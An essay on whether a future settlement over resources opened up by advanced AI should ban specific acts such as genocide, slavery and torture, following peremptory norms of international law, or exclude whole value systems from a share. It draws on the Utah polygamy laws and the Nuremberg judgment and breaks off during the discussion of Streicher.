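# Prohibiting acts versus excluding whole value systems from a share of the future

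## What peremptory norms forbid, and two ways to decide who gets a share

A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule of general international law that no state may set aside by treaty or consent. Most international law rests on agreement. Two states may swap territory or waive each other's debts, and a state that dislikes a treaty can usually stay out of it. But the ban on slavery is a peremptory norm, so if two governments signed a treaty to supply each other with slaves, it would have no legal force from the day they signed it.

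These rules may also offer a model for a much larger agreement. Advanced AI may give people control over far more resources than they have today, including some beyond Earth. People with very different value systems would then have to agree on who controls what. A value system is any doctrine, religion, ideology or set of goals that sets out what is worth bringing about and how people should live. A settlement is an agreement on who controls which resources and under what common rules. A share is the portion of those resources that the adherents of one value system may use as they see fit within those rules.

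Some value systems call for terrible acts. The drafters of a settlement could refuse those value systems a share of the future, or they could offer everyone a share and forbid the acts themselves, much as international law forbids genocide, enslavement and torture without forbidding anyone to believe in them. It is hard to say whether that approach would work for a settlement, partly because the legal definitions do not exclude belief entirely.

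### Eight norms and the acts they name

The standard definition comes from Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties (FCDO, 1980). A peremptory norm is one that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts and recognises as allowing no derogation, meaning that states cannot exempt themselves from it or suspend it. Only a later peremptory norm can modify it. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty also becomes void if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm.

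Article 53 does not list the peremptory norms. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, annexed a list of eight to its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022). Six are prohibitions on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination together with apartheid. The other two are the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, and the right of self-determination. The list is not exhaustive. The Commission explains in *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)* that it included only norms it had already named as peremptory in earlier work, so a norm's absence is weak evidence that it is not peremptory.

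According to the International Law Commission, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm at its conclusion is void in whole, and nobody may save the rest by cutting out the offending clause. If states wrote a settlement as a treaty and promised one group a share in which it could keep slaves, the entire division of resources would be void along with that promise. This would hold even for a state that had objected to the norm from the start. So peremptory norms already limit "as they see fit", at least where states are the parties. If companies or private groups made the settlement, the law of treaties would not apply to it directly, and the drafters would have to write in the limit themselves.

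Article 6 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a "national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such", wholly or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group.

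The definition of slavery is older. Jean Allain, in *Slavery Convention*, a legal history written for the UN, traces it to the 1926 convention of that name. A slave is a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The Rome Statute reuses this wording to define enslavement as the exercise of those powers. The definition does not depend on the owner's opinions, so it covers a planter who kept slaves for the money even if he thought slavery wicked, but not a pamphleteer who praised slavery and owned nobody.

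The usual definition of torture is in Article 1 of the *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*. It covers severe physical or mental pain or suffering inflicted intentionally, either for a purpose such as extracting information, punishing or intimidating, or for a reason "based on discrimination of any kind". A public official must inflict the pain, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. The Rome Statute's definition requires neither a purpose nor an official's involvement, but the victim must be in the custody or under the control of the accused. Both definitions exclude pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

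The Rome Statute's wording looks like the better starting point for a settlement, since a community living on its own share might have no public officials in the ordinary sense. The exemption for lawful sanctions would need more care, because a community that makes its own laws could call almost anything a sanction. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Convention against torture* notes a debate over whether Article 1 covers omissions as well as acts. If it doesn't cover omissions, a community could leave people in its care to suffer badly without breaking any rule against torture.

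### Where belief comes back in

Genocide is the clearest case of an offence that depends on the perpetrator's intent as well as the act. A gang that kills fifty members of a minority to get their land has committed murder, and perhaps a crime against humanity, but it has not committed genocide unless it also meant to destroy the group. A man who wishes the same minority gone but harms nobody has committed no crime.

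Courts rarely have direct evidence of intent, so they infer it from what people did and said. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice considered acts and intent in separate parts of its judgment on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. To assess intent, it considered factors including discriminatory laws, anti-Rohingya hate speech, forcible displacement and the selective targeting of Rohingya villages. The court found that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, the first time it had condemned a state for genocide, as Agence France-Presse reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). Hateful ideology thus served as evidence of the violence's purpose. Without one of the acts listed in the convention, hate speech would not have amounted to genocide, though incitement is a separate offence.

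Belief has a smaller role in the law of torture. A discriminatory reason is only one of several that can satisfy the Convention's definition. An interrogator who inflicts severe pain just to get a name, with no ill will toward the victim, also commits torture.

So a person's state of mind does matter in law, but it matters for deciding which crime that person's act was. This is very different from judging a doctrine and everyone who holds it.

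### The protection of inner belief

Human rights law goes further and protects belief itself from restriction. The main text is Article 18 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which 174 countries had ratified by 2024, according to *ICCPR Article 18*, a teaching outline from Brigham Young University. Article 18 separates the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief from the freedom to manifest it in worship, observance, practice and teaching. States may limit the manifestation of a belief if the limits are set by law and are necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others, but the article allows no such limits on the belief itself. Under Article 4, states may not suspend Article 18 even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

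In *General Comment No. 22* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, wrote that Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience. The article protects atheists and people with other non-religious convictions as much as members of old churches, so it also covers political ideologies and secular moral theories. Nobody may compel a person to reveal their beliefs. The scope of freedom of thought remains partly unclear. Shaheed (2021) urged the UN's human rights bodies to clarify it in *Freedom of thought*, a report he wrote as the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief.

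The ban on compelled disclosure would make it hard to hand out shares by creed, because officials would need to know who believed what. If they could not make people answer, they would have to rely on scriptures and party programmes, which many adherents read loosely, or guess from behaviour. People with something to lose would also have a strong reason to lie.

### Persecution, and whether denying a share would count

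The eight norms in the Commission's annex include the prohibition of crimes against humanity, but not freedom of belief. Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, lists persecution as a crime against humanity. It defines persecution as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights", contrary to international law, because of a group's identity. The grounds include politics, religion and culture as well as race and nationality. These grounds are wider than those in the law of genocide, which does not protect political groups.

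The crime has two further conditions. The deprivation must be connected with another act listed in Article 7, such as murder, imprisonment or deportation, or with another crime within the court's jurisdiction. It must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, backed by the policy of a state or organisation. When these conditions are met, depriving people of basic rights because of their creed is itself a forbidden act. Parties to a settlement that banned crimes against humanity would therefore break their own rule if they persecuted a sect in this way for its theology.

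Whether merely denying the sect a share would be persecution depends mostly on what its members would have left. If a settlement divided up everything, people without a share would have land, food and energy only with someone else's permission. If the parties withheld these things in order to destroy the sect, they would be committing extermination, which under the Rome Statute includes cutting off food and medicine to destroy part of a population. If the victims were a religious group, it could also be genocide. Even without that aim, someone would have to keep the excluded people off everyone else's territory. The obvious means are expulsion and detention, which are the kind of acts that, when linked to a deprivation of rights, make it persecution.

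Now suppose instead that the members keep their homes, incomes and votes, and lose only a claim to distant star systems that nobody has ever used. It is hard to see a severe deprivation of fundamental rights here, or an attack on a population. The charge of persecution would probably fail. (Exclusion by race would be another matter, since racial discrimination is on the Commission's list by name and discrimination by creed is not.)

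The milder exclusion would still be hard to reconcile with the Covenant. Article 26 guarantees equal protection against discrimination on grounds that include religion and "political or other opinion". The UN Human Rights Committee counts economic privileges for members of a dominant religion as discrimination against everyone else. It also regards limits on access to education, medical care or jobs as unlawful coercion when their purpose or effect is to press people to change their beliefs.

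The nearest precedent counts against defending the exclusion on the ground that a share is a bonus and that withholding a bonus coerces nobody. Yong-Joo Kang was a South Korean dissident whom a court sentenced to life imprisonment for espionage in 1986, based on confessions that he said were obtained through torture. The prison authorities classed him as a communist, a label he rejected, under an "ideology conversion system" that offered better treatment and better chances of parole to prisoners who changed their political views. Kang refused to convert and spent 13 years in solitary confinement. In *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), the UN Human Rights Committee found the system coercive and discriminatory, and condemned it for using these inducements to try to change prisoners' opinions.

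Kang's case is an imperfect match because he was a prisoner, and most people left outside a settlement would be in a very different position. The Committee also treated the system as a restriction on expressing and manifesting belief, which a state can in principle justify, and faulted South Korea for failing to show that it was necessary. Someone who wanted to exclude a murderous creed would say that exclusion is necessary to protect its future victims. That argument deserves consideration, but the excluder has the burden of showing that necessity. The most likely conclusion under present law is that denying people a share for belief alone, without taking away their livelihood, breaches no peremptory norm but is unlawful discrimination unless it is shown to be necessary.

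### The conduct rule and the value rule

A conduct rule gives every value system a share of the future as long as its adherents refrain from listed acts, while a value rule denies a value system a share because of its content, regardless of what its adherents have done.

A conduct rule and a value rule would agree in many cases. A movement that preaches slavery and keeps slaves fails both. But a sect whose books endorse slavery and whose members have never owned anyone gets a share under a conduct rule and may get none under a value rule. Only a conduct rule would exclude people who have a blameless creed but torture their prisoners, so a settlement with a value rule would still need a list of forbidden acts. The choice is therefore whether to add a test of belief to that list.

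The case for adding a value rule is mostly about timing. A conduct rule applies only once somebody has acted, and by then there may be victims, or the offenders may have become too strong to stop. Drafters can make a conduct rule apply earlier by listing preparatory offences, which are acts the law punishes because they lead towards a graver one. Treaties contain precedents for this. Allain notes that the 1956 supplement to the Slavery Convention obliges states to make it a crime to attempt enslavement or conspire in it, and Article 20 of the United Nations covenant requires them to ban war propaganda and incitement to violence. Each addition reduces the delay but also brings the rule nearer to policing speech and association. With enough additions, a conduct rule could in effect become a value rule.

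The Korean case also has a lesson for the conduct rule. In 1998 South Korea replaced its conversion system with an oath to abide by the law. On its face the oath governed only conduct, since it did not mention prisoners' opinions. But the UN Human Rights Committee found that it kept the coercive character of the old system, because the authorities applied it in a discriminatory way with the aim of changing prisoners' views. If the parties to a settlement want a promise to refrain from the listed acts, they should ask it of everyone.

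### Four ties between a doctrine and a forbidden act

How much a conduct rule requires of people depends on how their doctrine treats the forbidden act. The doctrine may permit the act, command it under certain conditions, always command it, or count it among its final goals. It also matters whether that permission, command or goal is a core commitment, meaning a belief or aim that adherents say they could not give up without abandoning the doctrine.

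A value system is least tied to a forbidden act when it merely permits the act. For centuries, as Allain recounts, Europeans broadly agreed that slavery was contrary to natural law yet lawful under the law of nations. Someone who accepted this view could own slaves but had no duty to, so they could have obeyed a ban without violating their conscience, even if they lost money or convenience. Doctrines of this sort can also survive without the permission. In 1815 the European powers declared their wish to see the slave trade abolished, and by the early 1970s there was a growing consensus that the ban on slavery was peremptory. A value rule written in 1700 to exclude every creed that tolerated slavery would have excluded much of Christian Europe, including churches whose later members campaigned for abolition.

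Someone whose values command an act only under certain conditions may never have to perform it. Classical utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness overall, commands torture if torturing one person is the only way to spare many others something worse. Most utilitarians expect never to face such a case. A conduct rule also gives them another reason not to torture, because they would have to count the loss of a share among the consequences. The risk is that, on rare occasions, torture would still produce the most happiness despite the penalty, or someone would persuade himself that it would.

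When a doctrine contains a standing command to do what a conduct rule forbids, its adherents disobey the doctrine every day they obey the rule. The religion of the Aztec state taught that the sun needed a regular supply of human blood, and its priests killed captives to provide it. A conduct rule would offer adherents of such a faith a share only if they neglected what they consider their most urgent duty. They might refuse, or they might reinterpret the duty and accept a substitute for the victims. A believer forcibly prevented from sacrificing might also feel excused, since the duty concerns his own conduct.

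Nobody is excused from a final goal in that way, because it is a state of the world that adherents want for its own sake, whoever brings it about. National Socialists came to treat the disappearance of the Jews as such a goal. In the spring and summer of 1944, while losing the war, the German authorities and their Hungarian allies still deported hundreds of thousands of Jews, most of them to Auschwitz. People with such a goal could agree to a conduct rule and keep it for years while they built up their strength. Others might offer them something in return for leaving the goal unfulfilled, in what philosophers call a moral trade, an exchange between parties with different moral views that each judges an improvement. Without such a bargain, they would have reason to obey only while they expected to be caught and stopped, and their share would give them more resources to pursue the goal if that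 expectation changed.

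## Polygamy and the Latter-day Saints: a religious duty meets a criminal law

In the nineteenth century the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, commonly called the Mormon Church, taught that God commanded its men to take more than one wife if their circumstances allowed. Congress at first banned the marriages and left the teaching alone. When the marriages continued, legislators passed laws against the teaching, the members and finally the church itself. In 1890 the church agreed to obey the ban.

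The Utah case shows only how a ban on an act works when believers think God requires the act, and what legislators do when the ban seems to be failing. It is no guide to treating a creed that demands something as grave as genocide, because polygamy breaches no peremptory norm. Its prohibition is not among the eight norms in the International Law Commission's annex.

### A duty on pain of damnation

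Joseph Smith, the church's founder, introduced plural marriage to a small circle in the early 1840s, after what members regard as a revelation. The church announced the doctrine publicly on 29 August 1852, according to its student manual *Official Declaration 1, Manifesto* (2002). By 1870, between 25 and 30 per cent of the population lived in polygamous households, according to a church estimate in Mormon Stories' *Utah polygamy and the manifesto*. In 1885, church leaders put the figure at no more than two per cent of the membership, but they counted only the husbands, as a share of all members, including children. Even on the higher estimate, most people did not live in polygamous households, although the church taught plural marriage as a duty.

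Congress passed its first ban on polygamy, the Morrill Act, in July 1862. Utah was still a territory, so Congress could legislate for it directly. Anyone in a territory who married while a husband or wife was still living faced a fine of up to $500 and up to five years in prison. Congress also annulled the territorial laws that supported polygamy, but said it would not interfere with the right to worship God "according to the dictates of conscience". The U.S. Supreme Court later reprinted the act in *The Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1890), a case about the church's property.

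The provisions described so far regulated conduct. But the act also barred religious and charitable corporations in the territories from holding more than $50,000 of real estate, apart from what they already owned. That cap applied whether or not anyone in the church practiced polygamy, and 25 years later it became the legal basis for seizing much of the church's land.

### Jefferson's line and the human sacrifice

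George Reynolds, an English immigrant and prominent member of the church, let his second marriage become a test case, as Teaching American History's *Reynolds v. United States* recounts. At his trial, according to the full opinion in Law.co's *Reynolds v. United States*, he proved that his church taught polygamy as a duty and that a man who refused it, when circumstances allowed, could expect "damnation in the life to come". He asked the judge to tell the jurors to acquit him if he had married out of religious duty. The judge refused, the jury convicted him, and in 1879 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim to religious freedom.

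The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to prohibit the free exercise of religion, but it does not define religion. Chief Justice Morrison Waite looked for its meaning in the history of the period, mostly in the writings of Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson had drafted the religious freedom statute that Virginia passed in the 1780s. In its preamble he wrote that letting officials restrain opinions because of their supposed "ill tendency" destroys religious liberty, and that officials may step in "when principles break out into overt acts against peace and good order". Waite also quoted an 1802 letter to a Baptist association in Danbury, in which Jefferson wrote that the powers of government "reach actions only, and not opinions". Waite concluded from these texts that Congress had no power over "mere opinion" but could reach actions that violated social duties or subverted good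 order.

Waite's historical argument is a little thin. Jefferson was in France when the Constitution was drafted, as Waite acknowledged, and he wrote the Danbury letter about a decade after the amendment took effect. Waite had better evidence from Virginia. In 1788, only a few years after passing Jefferson's statute, the state's legislators re-enacted an old English law that punished bigamy with death, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two.

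Waite then asked whether people who married out of religious duty should be exempt. He argued that an exemption would send only unbelievers to prison for an act that believers also committed. A court that refuses the exemption does not have to ask what anybody believes, which is much of the appeal of a conduct rule. Waite also asked whether a government would have to allow human sacrifice if someone thought it a necessary part of worship, or allow a widow to burn herself on her husband's funeral pyre if she believed she must. Excusing such practices, he wrote, would let every citizen "become a law unto himself".

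The sacrifice example establishes that a sincere religious duty cannot be enough for an exemption, but not that polygamy should be forbidden. A sacrifice kills someone, whereas Waite had to argue that polygamy did any harm at all. He relied on Francis Lieber, a political philosopher who held that polygamy leads to patriarchal rule and so to despotism. In the passage Waite paraphrased, which is in the notes to Empire and American Religion's *Reynolds v. United States* (2024), Lieber was arguing for the political superiority of the "European race". Waite himself wrote in the Court's opinion that polygamy was "almost exclusively a feature of the life of Asiatic and of African people" until the Latter-day Saints.

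Jefferson's distinction protects opinions but doesn't establish which acts to ban. A majority that dislikes a sect can respect the distinction and still outlaw whatever the sect does differently. The drafters of a settlement could guard against this by prohibiting only acts that peremptory norms of international law already forbid, since no one country's majority can create such a norm. Polygamy would not have been on that list in 1879 or today.

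Waite also discussed an English case about an omission, *Regina v. Wagstaff*. The parents had failed to call a doctor for their sick child because their religion led them to expect a cure by other means, and the court did not find them guilty of manslaughter. Waite accepted that result but thought it would have been different had they starved the child out of religious duty. The parents were mistaken about what would happen to the child, whereas Reynolds knew what he was doing and thought the law should not forbid it. A community that neglected people in its care could try the *Wagstaff* defence under a settlement, so drafters who want to cover neglect should decide in advance how far an honest mistake excuses it.

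### From the act to the member

The Reynolds trial also showed how hard the ban was to enforce. When an officer came to summon the second wife, Amelia Jane Schofield, as a witness, Reynolds would not tell him where she was, and the prosecution had to use her testimony from an earlier trial. The government challenged several potential jurors, all of whom were living or had lived in polygamy. Wives were often unwilling to testify, the ceremonies took place inside the church, and neighbours approved of polygamy.

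Congress responded with the Edmunds Act of 1882. It took the vote and the right to hold office from polygamists, from any man living with more than one woman, and from the women living with him. The penalty was now political, but it still depended on what people did. In *Murphy v. Ramsey* (1885) the Supreme Court praised the act for withdrawing political influence from those "practically hostile" to the monogamous family.

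The Edmunds-Tucker Act of 1887 went much further. It addressed the problem of proof by allowing a lawful wife to testify against her husband if she chose, according to the transcription in the Washington County Historical Society's *Text of the Edmunds-Tucker Act of 1887*. But it also dissolved the church as a corporation and ordered the Attorney General to seize the real estate it held above the 1862 cap, apart from places of worship, parsonages and burial grounds. Mormonr's *Edmunds-Tucker Act of 1887* records that the act also took the vote from the women of Utah, including those who had nothing to do with polygamy.

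In the neighbouring territory of Idaho, legislators targeted church membership directly. Every would-be voter had to swear that he was not a polygamist, that he did not encourage polygamy "publicly or privately", and that he belonged to no organisation that taught it as a duty or practised it as a rite. He also had to swear to an opinion, that the country's laws, as the courts interpreted them, were supreme over the teachings of any such organisation.

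Samuel Davis, a member of the church, took the oath and registered to vote. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to obstruct the law by swearing falsely about his membership, but not with having a second wife. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $500. His lawyers argued that the legislature could not disfranchise a man "who has never committed any crime" for belonging to a church. They also pointed out that the law covered only organisations that taught a crime as a duty or performed it as a rite, so members of a gang that existed purely to rob and murder would have kept their vote.

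The Supreme Court upheld the oath in *Davis v. Beason* in February 1890. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that if polygamy was a crime, then to teach and advise it was "to aid in [its] commission", and a state may punish people who aid a crime. This is the logic of preparatory offences. It is plausible for a preacher who urges a particular man to take a second wife, but it doesn't cover someone who sits in the congregation and says nothing. Field never explained why such a person should lose his vote, and his summary of the statute mentioned only people who had been convicted of crimes and people who advocated resistance to the law.

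By then federal officials were also claiming the church's property, which they valued at about $3 million. In May 1890 the Supreme Court upheld the dissolution and the seizure, six votes to three. The majority described the church as a "contumacious organization" that used its wealth to spread a forbidden practice. When a charity's purpose becomes unlawful, courts traditionally redirect its funds to the nearest lawful purpose, and the majority thought schools in Utah would qualify. Chief Justice Melville Fuller, who had succeeded Waite, dissented, and Field joined him. Fuller agreed that Congress could suppress polygamy with criminal laws, but not that it could confiscate property because the owners "may have been guilty of criminal practices". He added that if the church's purpose was as wicked as the majority said, no lawful purpose could closely resemble it.

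Fuller's objection shows that the conduct rule does not specify how many adherents have to offend before everyone loses the share. Most households in Utah were not polygamous, yet the government seized a fund to which the whole membership had contributed. A settlement that punishes entire communities for what some members do treats innocent members much as a value rule would, but if it punishes only the offenders, a community can go on sheltering them, as many in Utah did.

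### How the church gave way

The historian Edward Leo Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, calls *Davis v. Beason* the most crucial development in the church's change of course. The church's opponents in Congress promptly drafted the Cullom-Struble Bill, which would have extended Idaho's disfranchisement to the whole country. James G. Blaine, a powerful Republican, got the bill postponed on condition that the church change its position. In late June 1890 the church's leaders quietly decided to allow no more plural marriages in the United States. Officials unaware of the decision kept reporting new marriages, and some were looking for a way to take the church's four temples. They did so despite an 1888 agreement to leave the temples alone, according to Church News' *1890 manifesto was issued after vision and revelation* (1997).

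That September, Wilford Woodruff, the church's president, issued a public declaration known as the Manifesto, and on 6 October a general conference of the church accepted it as binding. In the text, printed in *Official Declaration 1*, Woodruff noted that Congress had forbidden plural marriage and that the Supreme Court had upheld the laws. He declared his "intention to submit" and advised members not to enter any marriage that the law forbade. He did not write that the doctrine was false or that Smith's revelation had been a mistake. In his journal, quoted in Alexander's *The Odyssey of a Latter-day Prophet*, he wrote that he was acting for the "Temporal Salvation of the Church" and felt that the Lord had inspired him.

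The change was only partial for some years. All the church's polygamous leaders went on living with their wives, according to Utah History to Go's *The History of Polygamy*. Joseph F. Smith, one of Woodruff's two counsellors, assured one of his plural wives that the Manifesto did not affect them. The church acknowledges in *Plural Marriage after the Manifesto* that a small number of new plural marriages took place with the approval of some leaders, mostly in Mexico and Canada but a few in the United States. These marriages became a national controversy after Reed Smoot, one of the church's apostles, won a seat in the US Senate in 1903. In April 1904 Smith, by then president of the church, made new plural marriages punishable by excommunication.

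Some believers refused to accept that God had withdrawn the command, and some of these joined groups, known collectively as Fundamentalist Mormons, that still believe in polygamy. Plural marriage was a core commitment for them, but most other members proved able to live without it. In 1879 the church would have said that the duty was binding on pain of damnation. Adherents' statements about what they could never give up are evidence, but in this case they were a poor predictor of what most members would do.

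### Revision or surrender

One can read this history as a success for conduct rules. The government demanded that people stop doing something, the church found a way to stop, and the religion survived with most of its beliefs intact. The church now teaches that monogamy is God's "standing law of marriage", in the words of its 2016 essay, and that God commanded exceptions at certain times. Plural marriage has gone from a standing duty to something God may command on occasion, a belief that is much easier to hold under a ban.

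Two of the church's beliefs made this possible. Its members believed that God still spoke to its president, so a new revelation could suspend an old one without discrediting it. They also believed they had a duty to perform temple rites on behalf of the dead, which competed with plural marriage. The president of one temple recorded, after talking to Woodruff, that this work "was considered of more importance" for the present than continuing plural marriage. A church with no living authority and only one overriding duty would have found the change harder.

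On a less comfortable reading, the ban on the act failed, and the church yielded only when its enemies threatened the whole institution. The dates favour this reading. When Woodruff issued the Manifesto in 1890, the Morrill Act had been in force for 28 years and the *Reynolds* decision was 11 years old. The new developments that year were the ruling on the Idaho oath, the bill in Congress, the judgment on church property and the danger to the temples. When Woodruff defended his decision to members in 1891, he asked them to weigh the practice against the loss of the temples, the confiscation of personal property, and the imprisonment of the leaders and "the heads of families".

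However, Woodruff's list included prison for heads of families, the ordinary penalty for the forbidden act, so it is not evidence of pressure on the church alone. He also told members that he would have given up the temples and gone to prison himself if God had not commanded otherwise. Even an outsider who doubts the revelation can accept that members would have found a plain surrender to Congress far harder to obey. No one ever tested the ban on the act by itself with effective enforcement, because by the time Congress made prosecution easier, it was also taking away votes and property.

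On balance, collective pressure explains the timing of the change better than the ban does, and the church's ability to revise its doctrine explains why it survived. This weakens the case for a settlement that relies on prohibiting acts alone. The 42-year delay between the Morrill Act and the threat of excommunication also matters. People can reasonably disagree about how much harm polygamy did in that time, but if the forbidden act had been slavery, a whole generation would have lived and died under it while the doctrine changed.

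### What later law kept

American courts have since rejected much of what worked against polygamy. In *Romer v. Evans* (1996) the Supreme Court struck down an amendment to Colorado's constitution that barred the state and its cities from protecting gay people against discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, cited *Davis v. Beason* as a precedent for laws that disfavour a group over its sexual practices. The majority replied that *Davis* was "no longer good law" so far as it allowed a state to deny people the vote for advocating a practice. It added that denying people the vote for their status would have to survive the strictest review, "a most doubtful outcome", but that a state could still take the vote from convicted felons. Scalia agreed that later cases had overruled *Davis* on mere advocacy. The distinction between belief and action has lasted much better, and Hermann (2009)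 describes it as a central principle of the American law on religious freedom.

The ban on the act of polygamy also survived. Before admitting Utah as a state in 1896, Congress required its constitution to declare polygamy "forever prohibited", and Utah cannot revoke that clause without the consent of the United States. Until 2020, bigamy in Utah was a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, as East Idaho News reported in *Bigamy is a felony in Utah*.

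That year Utah's legislators reduced polygamy to an infraction, on a par with a traffic ticket. The sponsor, Senator Deidre Henderson, argued that fear of prosecution had driven polygamous communities underground, according to FOX 13's *A new bill in the Utah legislature makes polygamy an infraction*. She told a committee that the wall the state had built to keep people out of polygamy was trapping them inside (FOX 13, *Polygamy bill clears a Utah House committee*, 2020). Abuse victims could not easily go to the police if doing so exposed their whole family to prison. Under the current statute, Utah Code's *Bigamy* (2025), inducing someone into bigamy by fraud, threats or coercion is still a felony, and bigamy alongside offences such as abuse or child marriage carries an even heavier penalty.

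## The Nuremberg judgment: punishing deeds, incitement and membership

National Socialism is a much harder case than polygamy for anyone who would rather ban acts than creeds. Its adherents murdered about six million Jews in pursuit of what had become one of its final goals. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried the movement's surviving leaders, convicted nobody of being a National Socialist, although the Allies had strong reasons to condemn the doctrine in 1945 and nobody in Germany could have stopped them.

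### The charges

Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States set up the tribunal by charter and supplied its judges. The prosecutors brought four counts: conspiracy, crimes against peace (planning or waging aggressive war), war crimes, and crimes against humanity. Crimes against humanity included the murder, extermination and enslavement of civilians, as well as persecution on political, racial or religious grounds. In October 1946 the judges convicted 19 of the 22 defendants and acquitted three.

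The judges did not base convictions on how fervently a man believed. They thought Hermann Göring, second only to Hitler in the regime, persecuted Jews mainly to get their property, and they found nothing to say in mitigation. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, was a rabid antisemite, but the judges convicted him for what he did in office, which included drafting and signing the laws that pushed Jews out of German life. Because writing a law is an act, a community that passed laws to persecute people within its own share of the future could not defend them as mere expressions of opinion.

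The prosecutors tried to use the conspiracy count to bring in the Nazi Party's doctrine. They dated the conspiracy from the party's founding in 1919 and argued that any significant part in the affairs of the party or the government was evidence of having joined the conspiracy. The judges rejected this argument and held that a criminal conspiracy must have a clearly outlined criminal purpose and must not be "too far removed from the time of decision and of action". The party's 1920 programme and Hitler's book *Mein Kampf* were not enough. The judges looked for a concrete plan to wage war and for the people who took part in it. They found that such plans existed by 5 November 1937, and probably earlier, because on that date Hitler revealed his aims to a small group in secret.

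For many years anyone could read the party's programme, but on the judges' test there may have been no conspiracy to punish. The judges quoted Paul Schmidt, the German foreign ministry's interpreter, who testified that the leaders' general aims of dominating Europe and seizing territory were apparent from the start, although they improvised each step. This favours value rules, but in those years the party also committed many acts that ordinary prosecutors could charge, including a failed coup in Munich in 1923, for which Hitler went to prison.

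The judges also did not punish the regime for murdering opponents and persecuting Jews inside Germany before the war, though they had no doubt that it had done so. The charter covered such acts only when they were connected with another crime within the tribunal's jurisdiction, such as aggressive war, and the judges found that connection unproven. In a settlement, many of the likely victims would be living on their persecutors' share, so drafters who copied the charter's condition would exempt some of the abuses they most need to stop.

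### Six organisations and their members

The prosecutors also asked the judges to declare six organisations criminal. If the judges did so, the charter allowed national courts to try people for having belonged, and defendants could not dispute that the organisation was criminal. The Allies' law for occupied Germany allowed penalties up to death for membership.

The indictment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces, requested the declarations "by reason of their aims and the means used". The judges called the procedure "far reaching and novel", warned that it could produce great injustice, and started from the principle that "criminal guilt is personal". They compared a criminal organisation to a conspiracy and required that people had formed or used it to commit crimes listed in the charter. A declaration would cover only members who had joined or stayed knowing of the crimes, or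 who had taken part in them personally. Conscripts with no choice were exempt unless they had committed crimes themselves.

Three organisations met the test: the SS, the Gestapo and the Leadership Corps. The SS, the party's elite corps, ran the concentration camps and carried out the extermination. The judges treated the Gestapo, or secret police, together with the SD, the SS's intelligence service. The Leadership Corps was the party's hierarchy of officials. The judges narrowed the declarations by leaving out the Gestapo's typists and janitors, the lowest ranks of party official, and everyone who had left before the war began on 1 September 1939. The prosecutors had never asked them to condemn the party's ordinary members.

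The judges interpreted "voluntary" membership broadly. They counted as volunteers some civil servants whom the government had transferred to the Gestapo, because refusing would only have meant resigning from their jobs.

The judges treated ideology as evidence of what SS members knew. They thought the crimes of the SS were too widespread to have stayed secret, and added that these crimes "followed quite logically from the principles on which it was organized". An SS man who had been taught for years about inferior races could not easily claim to be surprised by what his colleagues were doing. The International Court of Justice treated hate speech similarly in the Myanmar case, where it helped to show intent but was not itself the violation.

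The tribunal did not declare the SA, the party's street fighters, a criminal organization, though a court judging Nazi beliefs would almost certainly have done so. The SA had about four and a half million members at the end of 1933, had spread antisemitic propaganda from the movement's early days, and had brutally mistreated prisoners in the camps. But the judges did not find that its early violence was part of a plan for aggressive war. They concluded that after Hitler purged its leaders in 1934, its members did not generally take part in the later crimes or even know of them.

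The judges refused to condemn the other two bodies chiefly because they did not find that either had functioned as a group. The Reich Cabinet had held no meetings after 1937. The General Staff and High Command, as the prosecutors defined it, was a set of about 130 senior officers rather than an organization that anyone could knowingly join. Both bodies were also small enough for their guilty members to be tried individually, as the judges wanted.

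The membership test partly solves the problem seen in Utah, where a whole church was punished for the polygamous marriages of a minority, because it exempts members who were conscripted or didn't know about the crimes. It would probably not have exempted Samuel Davis, the Idaho voter with no second wife, because he belonged to his church voluntarily and must have known what some of its members did. Drafters who adopt the test would therefore need to reserve it for the gravest acts and ensure that members who disapprove can leave.

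### Streicher and Fritzsche

Julius Streicher was one of two defendants who had been mainly propagandists. He published *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic weekly whose circulation reached 600,000 in 1935. The judges acquitted him of conspiracy because he had never belonged to Hitler's inner circle and they saw no proof that he knew of the plans for war. They convicted him of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to death.

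The evidence against Streicher included 23 articles from 1938 to 1941 that preached extermination, and another 26 from August 1941 to September 1944, 12 of which he wrote himself. He denied knowing of the mass killings, but he read a Jewish newspaper that reported the numbers of dead. In November 1943 he quoted its statement that the Jews had virtually disappeared from Europe and commented that this was "not a Jewish lie". The judges held that inciting murder while the murders were going on was persecution in connection with war crimes. They believed his writing had led thousands of Germans to support the persecution, but they did not trace any particular killing to an article.

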